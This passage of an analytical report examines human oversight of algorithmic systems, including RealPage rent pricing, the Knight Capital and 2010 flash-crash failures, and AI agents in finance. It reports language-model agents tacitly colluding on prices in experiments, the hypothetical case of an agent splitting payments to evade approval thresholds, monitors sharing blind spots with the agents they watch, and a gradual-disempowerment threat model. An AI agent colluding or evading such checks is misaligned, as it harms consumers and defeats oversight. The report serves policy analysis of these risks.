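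The software does much less than an AI agent, since it mostly recommends a rent. RealPage's main pricing products are YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management. In 2017 the company bought a rival's product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), which relies on landlords to type in what they know about their own competitors. The fullest public description of the main products is the US government's amended complaint of January 2025, included in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The complaint is the government's account, and no trial has tested it because RealPage settled the federal case without admitting wrongdoing.

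### From leases to a recommended rent

According to the complaint, landlords gave RealPage updated records every night, covering each lease's length and its rent after discounts, the apartment's features, and how many people had visited or applied. RealPage also drew on its other products, which held data on more than 16 million apartments, including many whose landlords set rents by hand. Public listings show asking rents, but not the rents tenants agree to when they sign or renew a lease.

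Each night the software calculated a rent for every floor plan, which is a group of apartments with a similar layout:

1. It used leases from comparable buildings nearby to establish the lowest and highest market rents.
2. It forecast vacancies and applications, and compared the forecast with the leases signed so far.
3. If leasing ran ahead of the forecast or behind it, the software recommended a new rent. It could also recommend an increase when leasing was on track but competitors' rents had gone up.
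4. It estimated how many leases the building would gain or lose at each price, and chose the size of the change accordingly.

The software never recommended a rent below the market minimum, but it could recommend one above the market maximum. Once the manager had set a rent for the floor plan, the software priced each apartment based on factors such as its view and the date the lease would end. It set higher prices for leases that would expire when many other apartments were due to become vacant. RealPage strongly recommended a setting that made this step use competitors' data too. The complaint therefore alleges that competitors' private information would have influenced a building's rents even if the manager had overridden every recommendation.

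### Accepting and overriding

Managers had until 9:30 each morning to accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's or enter another. They could accept all the recommendations at once but had to reject them one at a time, giving a business reason for each. Nearby building work counted as a reason, but simply preferring a different price did not. A RealPage pricing adviser read the reasons and took any disagreement to the manager's regional boss. Poland's job centre clerks likewise had to justify their decisions only when they disagreed with the computer.

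RealPage also urged landlords to let the software accept its own recommendations, with default limits of a 3% change per day and 8% per week. The complaint alleges that RealPage trained its advisers to suggest that landlords who refused switch the feature on with limits of 0%. The software then accepted no changes, but the adviser only had to persuade the landlord to widen the limits.

RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it. According to the complaint, the average acceptance rate by that definition was 40 to 50% for new leases between 2017 and mid-2023. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. If the software recommended $2,000 and the manager charged $1,970, RealPage would count that as a rejection, even though the manager may have based the rent largely on the recommendation.

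RealPage (2024) replied publicly that customers always have full discretion, are never punished for declining, and accept recommendations far less often than critics had alleged. The company put the acceptance rate below 50%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*. That agrees with the complaint's figure for the narrow definition, so the two sides disagree less about how often managers accepted recommendations than about what the rate means. Even the wider figures don't establish how much the software influenced rents, because a manager without it might have chosen a similar rent.

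By RealPage's figures, these managers overrode their software far more often than the Polish clerks, who changed fewer than 4% of profiles. But the managers worked for landlords, and a manager who rejects a rent because it might leave apartments empty is not protecting tenants from overpaying.

### Two landlords and a higher rent

Suppose two landlords each own 100 similar apartments, and nobody else rents out any nearby. Each landlord can fill at most 98 at a time because of gaps between tenants. Their managers can charge $1,500 or $1,600 a month per apartment. The numbers are invented and leave out running costs.

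| Own rent | Competitor's rent | Apartments let | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $1,500 | 96 | $144,000 |
| $1,600 | $1,500 | 89 | $142,400 |
| $1,600 | $1,600 | 93 | $148,800 |
| $1,500 | $1,600 | 98 | $147,000 |

A manager should accept a recommendation of $1,600 if they expect the competitor to charge the same, but reject it if they expect the competitor to stay at $1,500. Shared software can change what managers expect. The complaint quotes a RealPage executive as saying that landlords who used it would "likely move in unison versus against each other".

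If both managers accept, each landlord earns $4,800 more per month than when both charged $1,500. The tenants of 186 apartments each pay $100 more, or $18,600 in total, and six households have to live elsewhere. The landlords together gain only $9,600 because they lose the rent on the six empty apartments.

Neither manager has made a mistake by the employer's standard. Each sees a market range, a forecast and a price, but not the $18,600. When one landlord raises the rent, the other landlord's tenants are also harmed, because they lose a cheaper alternative and their own landlord can more easily charge them more. Neither manager has a reason to correct this externality.

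The result depends on how full the buildings can get. If a landlord could fill all 100 apartments by charging $1,500 while the competitor charged $1,600, the landlord would collect $150,000 and earn more by undercutting. A manager might then reject the higher rent out of self-interest, so keeping rents high would require some way to discourage rejections. The complaint alleges that RealPage's written justifications and pricing advisers discouraged them.

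### Evidence on what tenants paid

Higher rents in buildings that use the software could come from coordination or from better forecasting, which also leads landlords to charge more when demand is strong. In a recession, landlords who simply react faster to demand should cut rents sooner than others, while landlords who act together should keep them up.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, compared users and non-users of pricing software in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. Their data covered 7.2 million apartments by 2019. They used press releases, archived websites and social media to work out when each management company adopted the software. During the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, buildings managed with the software had lower rents and fewer vacancies than comparable buildings. In the recovery, they had higher rents and more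 vacancies. The software therefore made rents respond faster to the market, and some tenants benefited during the recession.

There were also signs of coordination. Users charged more and had more vacancies in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same program, but the spread of the rival program made no clear difference. If the software had only helped landlords react faster, rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction. Local differences in costs could still explain the pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim modelled how renters in ten cities choose apartments. They then tested whether rents matched what landlords would charge to maximise their own profits or the joint profits of everyone using the same program.

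For 2009 to 2017, the assumption that landlords maximized joint profits fitted the data better among both RealPage's and LRO's customers. The test statistics were 2.93 and 2.67, and anything above 1.96 counts as significant. After RealPage bought LRO, the test for full coordination among all its customers was inconclusive, perhaps because the two programs still ran separately. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent in 2019. Across 4.2 million apartments, that is about $1.26 billion a year, although they give $1.5 billion.

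The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), published by the White House that December, arrived at a larger figure. It put the cost at $70 a month per apartment, or 4% of rent, and at $3.8 billion for 2023. The calculation rests on elasticity, which measures how strongly demand falls when the price rises. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), which took its values from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, a typical building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses 4.79% of its demand. If all buildings do so together, demand falls by only 1.93%. In a standard model, a landlord who maximises profit sets the rent so that

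(rent − cost) / rent = 1 / elasticity

A landlord acting alone would therefore take a margin of 21% of the rent. If all landlords acted as one, they would take 52%. For landlords who share a program, the Council interpolated linearly between the two elasticities according to the program's share of the market. If one program covers a fifth of the apartments, the elasticity is about 4.2, and the most profitable rent is just under 4% higher than for a landlord acting alone, assuming costs stay the same.

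The Council assumed that landlords were coordinating, citing Calder-Wang and Kim's research, so its estimate of what coordination would cost isn't independent evidence that coordination happened. Both estimates leave out tenants in other buildings, whose landlords can also charge more when their competitors do, so the total could be higher.

### Objections to the evidence

RealPage says that its software recommends decreases as well as increases, and that buildings using it have fewer vacancies than the national average. It also points to its small market share, which it put at less than 7% of US rental units for its two main products and less than 4% for LRO, according to Multifamily Dive. But tenants look for apartments in one area, and RealPage's share there can be much higher. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that North Carolina's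 attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham.

An article on PYMNTS, drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, argues that landlords gain little from coordinating when their buildings are nearly full. A competitor without vacancies can't take many of a landlord's tenants, so the landlord risks little by raising the rent alone. This could explain why Calder-Wang and Kim found an effect of only $25.

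Shared information might also change rents without any collusion. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), proposes a method for working out which rents better information alone could explain. Calder-Wang and Kim themselves, who had no access to the algorithm, note that a statistical error could make software underestimate how many tenants a higher rent drives away. Rents could then look coordinated even if no one meant to coordinate them.

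These objections weaken the charge of price-fixing more than they weaken the scope claim. If the software inflated rents by accident, the managers still had no reason to reject the rents it recommended. But if it mostly made rents follow the market more closely, it is harder to say that tenants as a whole were worse off, and there may have been little broad harm to overlook.

### Remedies for the data and for the manager

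The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case the following January. The department agreed a settlement with RealPage in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms, some of which concern the software and some the person who approves its recommendations:

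| Term of the settlement | What it acts on |
|---|---|
| No private data from competing buildings when calculating a rent, with narrow exceptions | Shared data |
| Training data at least 12 months old and not from current leases | Shared data |
| As much room to go below the market minimum as above the maximum | Algorithm |
| No obstacles to overriding and no incentives to accept | Person approving |
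| Each landlord sets its own limits for automatic acceptance | Person approving |

In the example of the two landlords, making the recommended rent easier to override would help only if a landlord could earn more by undercutting the other. If both landlords earn more at $1,600, their managers will accept that rent however easy it is to refuse. The rules on data are more promising because they change the recommendation itself, so they can help tenants even if every manager accepts it without checking. A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, and the judgment lasts up to seven. Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* quotes a critic who thinks the settlement gives algorithmic price-fixing a green light.

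In October 2025 New York State banned landlords from using software to coordinate rents, and California protected the people who approve prices by making it illegal to coerce anyone into adopting a price that a shared algorithm recommends. When Berkeley, California, passed a ban, RealPage sued the city, calling the ordinance an unconstitutional ban on lawful speech. A submission to Los Angeles County urged the county to request wording in the federal judgment that would preserve state and local governments' power to restrict such software.

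Tenants began suing RealPage and its customers in 2022, after an investigation by ProPublica. On 15 October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The 41 paying companies deny wrongdoing. *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, published by Realtid, reports that the settlements don't cover RealPage and that the case against it continues. The settlements compensate people who rented during a seven-year period, but the money equals only about three and a half months of the extra rent that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate for all users of the software.

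The managers' freedom to override the software also mattered in court. US judges treat plain price-fixing between competitors as illegal without asking about its effects. For other arrangements, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court in the tenants' case chose the second, more lenient test partly because landlords had not fully delegated pricing to the algorithm. Green warned that an official who reviews an algorithm can give it legitimacy without making it safe. Here, human oversight strengthened the landlords' legal position, whether or not it helped tenants.

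### AI agents that set prices

The settlement's data rules won't help if pricing programs can coordinate without sharing private data. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a study of German petrol stations that found prices rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms in markets with two competing stations, but not where a station had no competitor.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested language-model agents in simulated markets with a few sellers. In each round, each agent read a record of past prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for later rounds and set a price. The agents couldn't communicate with one another and nobody told them to collude, but they quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Small, seemingly innocent changes to the wording of their instructions substantially changed how high prices went.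 The agents' tendency to avoid starting price wars contributed to the high prices.

In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell, and prices depended on the total supply. The agents divided up the market, which also reduces competition.

A person approving prices in the first experiment would have seen an instruction to make a profit, a proposed price and perhaps a note that a price cut might provoke the competitor, but no message to a competitor and no private data. A sensible manager would approve the price, and might well have reasoned the same way. US competition law wouldn't necessarily give the manager a reason to refuse, because it generally forbids agreements to raise prices, not high prices that competitors reach independently.

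In real markets, unlike in these simulations, new sellers can enter, customers can bargain, and competitors may use different models with different instructions. Still, an agent is easier to test than a human manager. Before using an agent, a company could run it against copies of the same agent and see whether prices settle above the competitive level. But a company that found its agent earned more by avoiding price wars would have little reason to change it, so a regulator would probably have to require the test and decide what happens to agents that fail.

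## Trading programs and AI agents in finance

An apartment manager using RealPage has until 9:30 a.m. to consider a rent. People who supervise automated trading have much less time, because the programs can trade more than a thousand times a second, so trading firms don't approve each order. Their staff set up the programs, watch screens that show what the programs have bought and sold, and can disconnect them, an arrangement known as a human on the loop. Two accidents in American markets, both older than today's AI agents, happened under this kind of supervision.

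### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a New Jersey brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million on unintended trades and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

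One of Knight's programs took customers' orders and sent them to the exchanges in smaller pieces. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the program might send ten orders for 100 and then stop. Knight stopped using one of the program's functions, called Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

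In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading service that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician had to copy the code onto eight servers and missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody did. On the eighth server, the switch still turned on Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should.

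At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system began e-mailing staff messages that contained the words "Power Peg disabled". These messages were the first sign of the problem, and the system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the opening, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose requests it had already filled. From 212 customer orders, the program made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, though part of it depended on the prices at which Knight could later close these positions. At that rate, someone who took five minutes to decide whether to disconnect the program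 would have added about $50 million to the loss.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems couldn't match to a customer. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed that limit in less than a second. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and sent no alerts. It also didn't display the limit, so anyone watching had to remember it.

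The staff had the authority to disconnect the program but no instructions about when to do so, and they tried to repair it while it was running. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which was a reasonable guess because the new code was what had changed. But the removal left Power Peg on those servers too, and the switch turned it on there as well. Sterz and colleagues count knowing which intervention would help as part of epistemic access. In this costly case, the staff could stop the program but lacked that knowledge.

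The Knight case supports the capacity claim mainly for the period after the market opened, when human supervision was close to hopeless. Supervision would have taken little effort before then. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented the whole event, and anyone who understood the e-mails had almost an hour and a half to act on them before the open.

The trades also harmed other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Some investors got worse prices as a result, though others got better ones. Even so, Knight suffered most of the damage, and any competent reviewer would have called the trades a mistake, so the case provides little evidence about the scope claim.

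### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Two years earlier, prices had collapsed without any broken server. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down that day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered most of that loss almost as quickly. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

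At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Its designers presumably reasoned that a busy market can absorb more selling.

High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within seconds or minutes and avoid holding much for long, bought many of the contracts. When they reached the most they were built to hold, they began selling too. There were few other buyers, so the programs mostly traded contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

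This repeated trading counted as volume. For example, if traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, a program that follows the 9% rule sells 900 in the next. If the same contracts change hands repeatedly and volume rises to 40,000, the program sells 3,600, even though hardly anyone new is buying.

At many other firms, programs automatically stopped trading because prices were moving abnormally. Staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong or something terrible had happened, and some stayed out of the market until they knew. This was prudent for each firm, but it removed buyers when the market needed them.

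At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The pause gave people little time to understand what was happening, but it interrupted the rapid trading that the selling program was responding to and let buy orders collect before trading resumed.

Individual shares had no such pause and kept falling for several minutes. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

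The crash fits the scope claim quite well. Each program followed its instructions, and a supervisor at a high-frequency firm would have had no reason to object when the firm's program sold contracts it had no room to hold. The selling program may not fit, because a careful supervisor might well have refused to ignore the price. The same company had made a similar sale earlier that year, taking price and time into account, and that sale took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

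The Chicago exchange disputed the official account, arguing that the big sale was too small a share of trading to explain the fall. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash, and he later pleaded guilty. But his orders could have contributed to a crash of this kind only because so many other programs reacted to market activity.

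### Limits, price bands and circuit breakers

American regulators responded mainly with automatic limits rather than more supervisors. These are the main ones, together with the kill switch that many trading firms and exchanges keep for emergencies:

| Control | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | A broker's orders exceed a preset amount, or look erroneous or duplicated | The broker's system rejects the orders |
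| Price band | A share's price reaches a set distance from its recent average, 5% for most large companies | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | A 15-minute halt at the first two levels, and no more trading that day at the third |
| Kill switch | A person or a monitoring program decides that a system is misbehaving | The system's orders stop |

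Market-wide circuit breakers were introduced after the crash of October 1987, but the fall on 6 May 2010 wasn't deep enough to trigger them. Regulators later lowered the thresholds and added the price bands for individual shares.

A human approver considers whether a particular order makes sense. Most of these controls instead measure a total, such as a firm's exposure or how far a price has moved. They are crude because a price band also blocks legitimate trades when a company really has lost a tenth of its value overnight. But the total mattered in both accidents. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a person reviewing one would have seen nothing odd. A limit on the firm's total position would have stopped the program without anyone understanding Power Peg.

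People still do most of the thinking, but they do it beforehand, when they choose the thresholds, and during a halt, when they find out what has happened. Choosing thresholds is much like a supervisor setting limits before an agent runs. Because the controls apply to every firm in the market, they also address each firm's reluctance to hold back alone.

The evidence that trading pauses work is encouraging but limited. The best evidence may come from the flash crash, when the futures contract had a pause and began to recover within seconds, while individual shares had none and kept falling. But the two markets differ in many ways, so comparing them is a poor test of the pause, and the futures price might have recovered without it.

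In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide circuit breaker halted US trading on four days, and trading resumed each time without a repeat of the 2010 flash crash. Prices kept falling that month, but halts are meant to prevent panic and distorted prices, not justified losses. Nobody knows how those days would have gone without the halts.

Two other episodes went worse. On 24 August 2015 the price bands caused more than 1,200 pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. With so much trading paused, traders struggled to value the funds, and some funds sold far below the value of their holdings. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide breaker that closed the exchanges for the day after a 7% fall. The second time it was triggered, trading ended within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that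 week. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt could trap them, which would mean the breaker had sped up the fall it was supposed to contain.

Knight's loss illustrates a different weakness, which is that automatic limits aren't subject to fatigue but still depend on people to install them, and those people's reviews can be superficial. In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted a rule requiring pre-trade limits, and Knight was bound by it at the time of its accident. Knight's compliance staff made an inventory of the firm's controls and concluded that they were sufficient, without considering what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk had gone on using test data after a weekend exercise. The firm fixed that problem but didn't ask whether other systems could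 send bad orders. In March 2012 its chief executive signed the yearly compliance certificate.

### What AI agents do in finance so far

The programs of 2010 and 2012 followed fixed rules, but an AI agent can decide which account to move money from or how to interpret a headline, so its designers can't list everything it might do. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, as warning that an agent's actions and abilities can change over time, especially when it gets new tools or prompts. A bank may therefore be running an agent that is rather different from the one it tested months earlier.

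Use is growing fast but is mostly cautious. According to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 52% of financial firms in a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance said they were using agents, but 29% of all respondents were only running pilots. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a speech on 30 June 2026 that firms mostly gave autonomous AI lower-risk operational tasks in trading, as Seers reported for Reuters. In November, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

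The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* details a working arrangement from the FSB's draft guidance of June 2026. A large international bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day for signs of fraud. Looking at each signal for one second would take about 2,800 people working eight-hour shifts. Instead, an agent studies the data and proposes rules for spotting fraud, and human analysts approve every rule before the bank uses it. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's rules on card fraud, and the bank credits the system with helping to cut fraud losses by over 20% from the year before.

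The analysts can be useful here because there are few enough rules to think about and each one affects many transactions. The programmers who examined an agent's plan more closely than its commands took a similar approach. But the bank's results don't show how many bad rules the analysts caught, or whether losses would have fallen just as much without their approval.

In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, Barr said that large banks had found outside AI agents trying to carry out transactions in customers' accounts. The banks couldn't verify that the agents were genuine or that the customers had agreed. According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), Barr named no banks and gave no number of incidents. It is unclear how often this has happened or whether anyone lost money.

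Much of what regulators say about agents is still a forecast. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87% of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed for its November stability report named AI as a salient risk. But their concerns were partly about cyberattacks and AI companies' debt, and a survey of concerns can't establish how likely any of these risks is.

### The same news and the same sale

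The forecast that matters most for the scope claim is that many agents will do the same thing at once. Put together from the warnings by Barr and Breeden and from what happened in 2010, the mechanism has five steps:

1. Many investment funds use agents built on a small number of AI models, which their developers trained on overlapping data.
2. A piece of news arrives, such as a report that a large bank may have hidden its losses. The agents read it within moments of each other and interpret it in a similar way.
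3. Each agent sells the bank's shares, which would be a sensible precaution for a fund acting alone.
4. The sales push the price down. The agents treat the lower price as further bad news, or reach a limit on losses, and sell more.
5. The funds that might have bought at the lower price use similar agents, so they stay away too.

Suppose there are 100 funds, and each has a 10% chance of selling after an unclear piece of news. If the funds decide independently, about 10 will sell, and the chance that 30 or more do so is less than one in a million. If all of them use the same model and give it the same information, the average is still 10 sellers, but there is a 10% chance that all 100 sell and a 90% chance that none do.

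Between these extremes, the usual spread around the average depends on how closely the funds' decisions go together:

standard deviation of the number of sellers = √[n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)]

Here n is the number of funds, p is each fund's chance of selling, and r is the correlation between any two funds' decisions, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With 100 funds and a 10% chance of selling, the standard deviation of the number of funds that sell is 3 if r is 0 and 30 if r is 1. It is about 14 if r is 0.2, so large joint sales can become regular even when the funds' decisions are far from identical.

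A supervisor at one fund can't see any of this, because her agent sells after a tenth of such news items in either world and each sale has a good explanation. The danger lies in the correlation across funds, which only someone with records from many of them could calculate. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, a 2025 paper on AI, makes a general point very close to the scope claim, that firms' collective behaviour can put the financial system at risk even where regulators manage the risks of individual firms well.

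Human approval could help a little by making the funds less alike. If every fund had a manager who independently rejected half of the agent's proposed sales, about 50 funds would sell on the bad day instead of 100. But the managers' decisions would probably not stay independent for long, because they would be reading the same news and similar, probably persuasive, explanations from their agents. They would also know that they were unlikely to be fired for selling when everyone else did.

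The full sequence may not happen. Funds have different holdings, instructions and time horizons, so two agents that agree about the news may still do opposite things. A pension fund with spare cash may buy what a nervous hedge fund is selling. Cook (2025), speaking as a Federal Reserve governor in *A Policymaker's View Of Financial Stability*, said that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease stability. People also panic together without AI, and an agent that did not join in would be an improvement.

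This worry predates the current agents. The Financial Stability Board reviewed AI in finance in 2024 and named market correlations among the main weaknesses that AI could make worse (*FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*). The last two steps in the sequence resemble what simpler programs did in 2010. The first step is a prediction about how many firms will hand trading decisions to the same few models, and it has not come true so far.

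### Deposits that leave in minutes

Barr applied similar reasoning to ordinary bank accounts. A bank lends out most of the money customers deposit, so even a healthy bank can run short if too many ask for their money at once. Fear of this gives every customer a reason to withdraw early. Until now, a customer has had to notice the trouble and order the transfer. An agent could watch for signs of trouble, or for a better interest rate elsewhere, and move the money immediately. If many customers used similar agents, Barr warned, a run could unfold within minutes, faster than banks can raise cash or regulators can step in.

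In a hypothetical example, a bank holds €10 billion in deposits and can pay out €2 billion at once. By borrowing against its loans, it could raise another €2 billion by the next day. AI agents manage €3 billion of the deposits. The bank can pay if the agents withdraw that money over a week, but if they try to withdraw it all within ten minutes, the bank runs out of cash with €1 billion in withdrawal requests unpaid, even though its loans are as sound as before.

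Phones and online banking have already made bank runs fast, and agents would make them faster. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, withdrew $42 billion in one day, mostly without agents as far as anyone knows. Deposit insurance should also help, since customers whose whole balance is insured have little reason to join a run. But it wouldn't stop agents from moving money to get a better interest rate, and companies often hold far more than the insured amount.

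Barr asked for strict authentication, explicit verification of the customer's consent to each action, technical limits on what an agent may do, and rules that require agents to respect norms and values. Checking consent deals with the agents that banks have already found in customers' accounts. It does much less about runs, because customers in a run of this kind want their money out, so a bank that verified every request would still approve them all and run out of cash.

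Asking customers to confirm each transfer could still help, even if they catch no mistakes, because they take time to answer. If the requests in the example were spread over a day because people were at work or asleep, the bank could borrow what it needed and pay everyone. A compulsory wait would delay transfers more reliably and without anyone's judgement, since a customer who reads "Your bank may be failing. Move your savings?" is likely to press yes within seconds.

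### Approval for large transactions

According to Seers, Breeden said in June that requiring a person to approve everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic". The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published for consultation three weeks earlier, lists 12 non-binding practices, including human oversight that matches an AI system's risk, autonomy and complexity. According to The Asian Banker, the draft accepts that real-time human monitoring becomes impractical as agents multiply, because an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. It recommends that people set the agents' boundaries while other AI systems monitor the agents and alert staff when something looks wrong.

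The draft nevertheless proposes a person's approval, or two separate authorisations, when an agent makes a payment above a set value. It also proposes restricting agents' access to payment systems and recording every transaction they make. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the final version of 15 October is stricter about human oversight. The FSB now describes more intensive oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. It also dropped its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

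Breeden objects to human approval of all actions, while the FSB wants it for a few, so their positions are compatible. Suppose a bank's agents make 100,000 payments a day, of which 200 exceed €1 million. At five minutes each, checking every payment would take more than 1,000 people. Checking the 200 large ones would take about 17 hours, a day's work for two or three people. Checking the large payments is a sensible use of human attention, because the checkers could phone the recipient or ask a colleague, and a wrong payment of that size may be hard to get back.

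Neither the draft nor the press accounts of the final version include a detection rate for people who approve agents' payments, so it is unclear how well this approval works. Professional testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Bank staff who handle 200 payments a day with their employer's money at stake should do better, but a bank could test this by planting false payments, and regulators could ask for the result.

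An agent that has learned that payments above the €1 million threshold wait for hours might also split one into several smaller payments, simply because that finishes the job sooner. A limit on the total an agent can send in a day would prevent this. Knight had failed to connect a limit of this kind to its order program.

Tracking totals is also the only way to catch the larger dangers. No rule about big transactions would have stopped Knight, whose trades averaged about 100 shares. In a bank run, most ordinary customers' withdrawals would be far below any threshold, and in the example of the 100 funds, each sale might be routine for the fund that makes it. Human approval of large payments protects a bank and its customers from expensive mistakes, but it doesn't protect the market from the combined effect of many small, correct decisions.

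Breeden said the Bank of England is considering new guardrails, as well as a circuit breaker or kill switch for the whole market, which could restrict or halt trading if malfunctioning AI set off a crash. It is also considering whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption. The Bank insisted for years that its existing rules were enough, but it is now signalling that agents may need separate rules.

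A market-wide kill switch for AI would be harder to design than today's circuit breakers. A circuit breaker reacts to prices, which everyone can see, but using the kill switch would require someone to judge that the models are faulty rather than responding correctly to bad news. Stopping only the AI systems could remove buyers as well as sellers, as happened in 2010 when cautious firms withdrew. Knight's staff could disconnect their program but had no rule for when to do it, so the authority in charge of the kill switch would need to set such a rule before an emergency.

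AI systems that monitor other AI systems can act fast enough, but they may miss the same things as the systems they watch. In Anthropic's experiment, people and the classifier often missed the same things. If a bank's trading agent and its monitor run on the same model, a false report that fools one could easily fool the other, and the monitor would approve the sale as a reasonable response to the news. The FSB warns in its draft that financial firms already depend on a few providers of models and computing. A regulator that wants independent checks may have to ask both whether a bank has a monitor and what that monitor is built on.

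## Whether supervised delegation can cost society control of the economy

In its most general form, the scope claim is that companies and governments might hand more and more of their work to AI agents, each with a competent supervisor, until people as a whole had little influence over the economy. This could happen without anyone choosing it or any supervisor making a mistake. The loss would have no specific date, unlike a market crash that is over within hours, and no one could put a sum on it, as tenants can with a higher rent.

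### How people could lose influence without an error

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop this argument at length. They call people disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Their argument also covers culture, but for the economy and the state it runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and states broadly serve people, though far from perfectly.
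2. They do so partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and perhaps more because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
3. AI becomes able to do nearly all of this work better or more cheaply, and organisations that hold back lose out to those that don't.
4. Each replacement can make sense for the organisation concerned, and each agent can do exactly what its supervisor wants.
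5. As institutions need people less, people's hold over them weakens.
6. Economic power buys political influence and political power shapes the economy, so a loss in one spreads to the other.
7. People may therefore lose influence over both, perhaps permanently.

In one of their examples, farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because they do useful work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of its income for over a century. The state also depends on people, because it needs their taxes and its police officers and clerks can refuse orders they find abhorrent.

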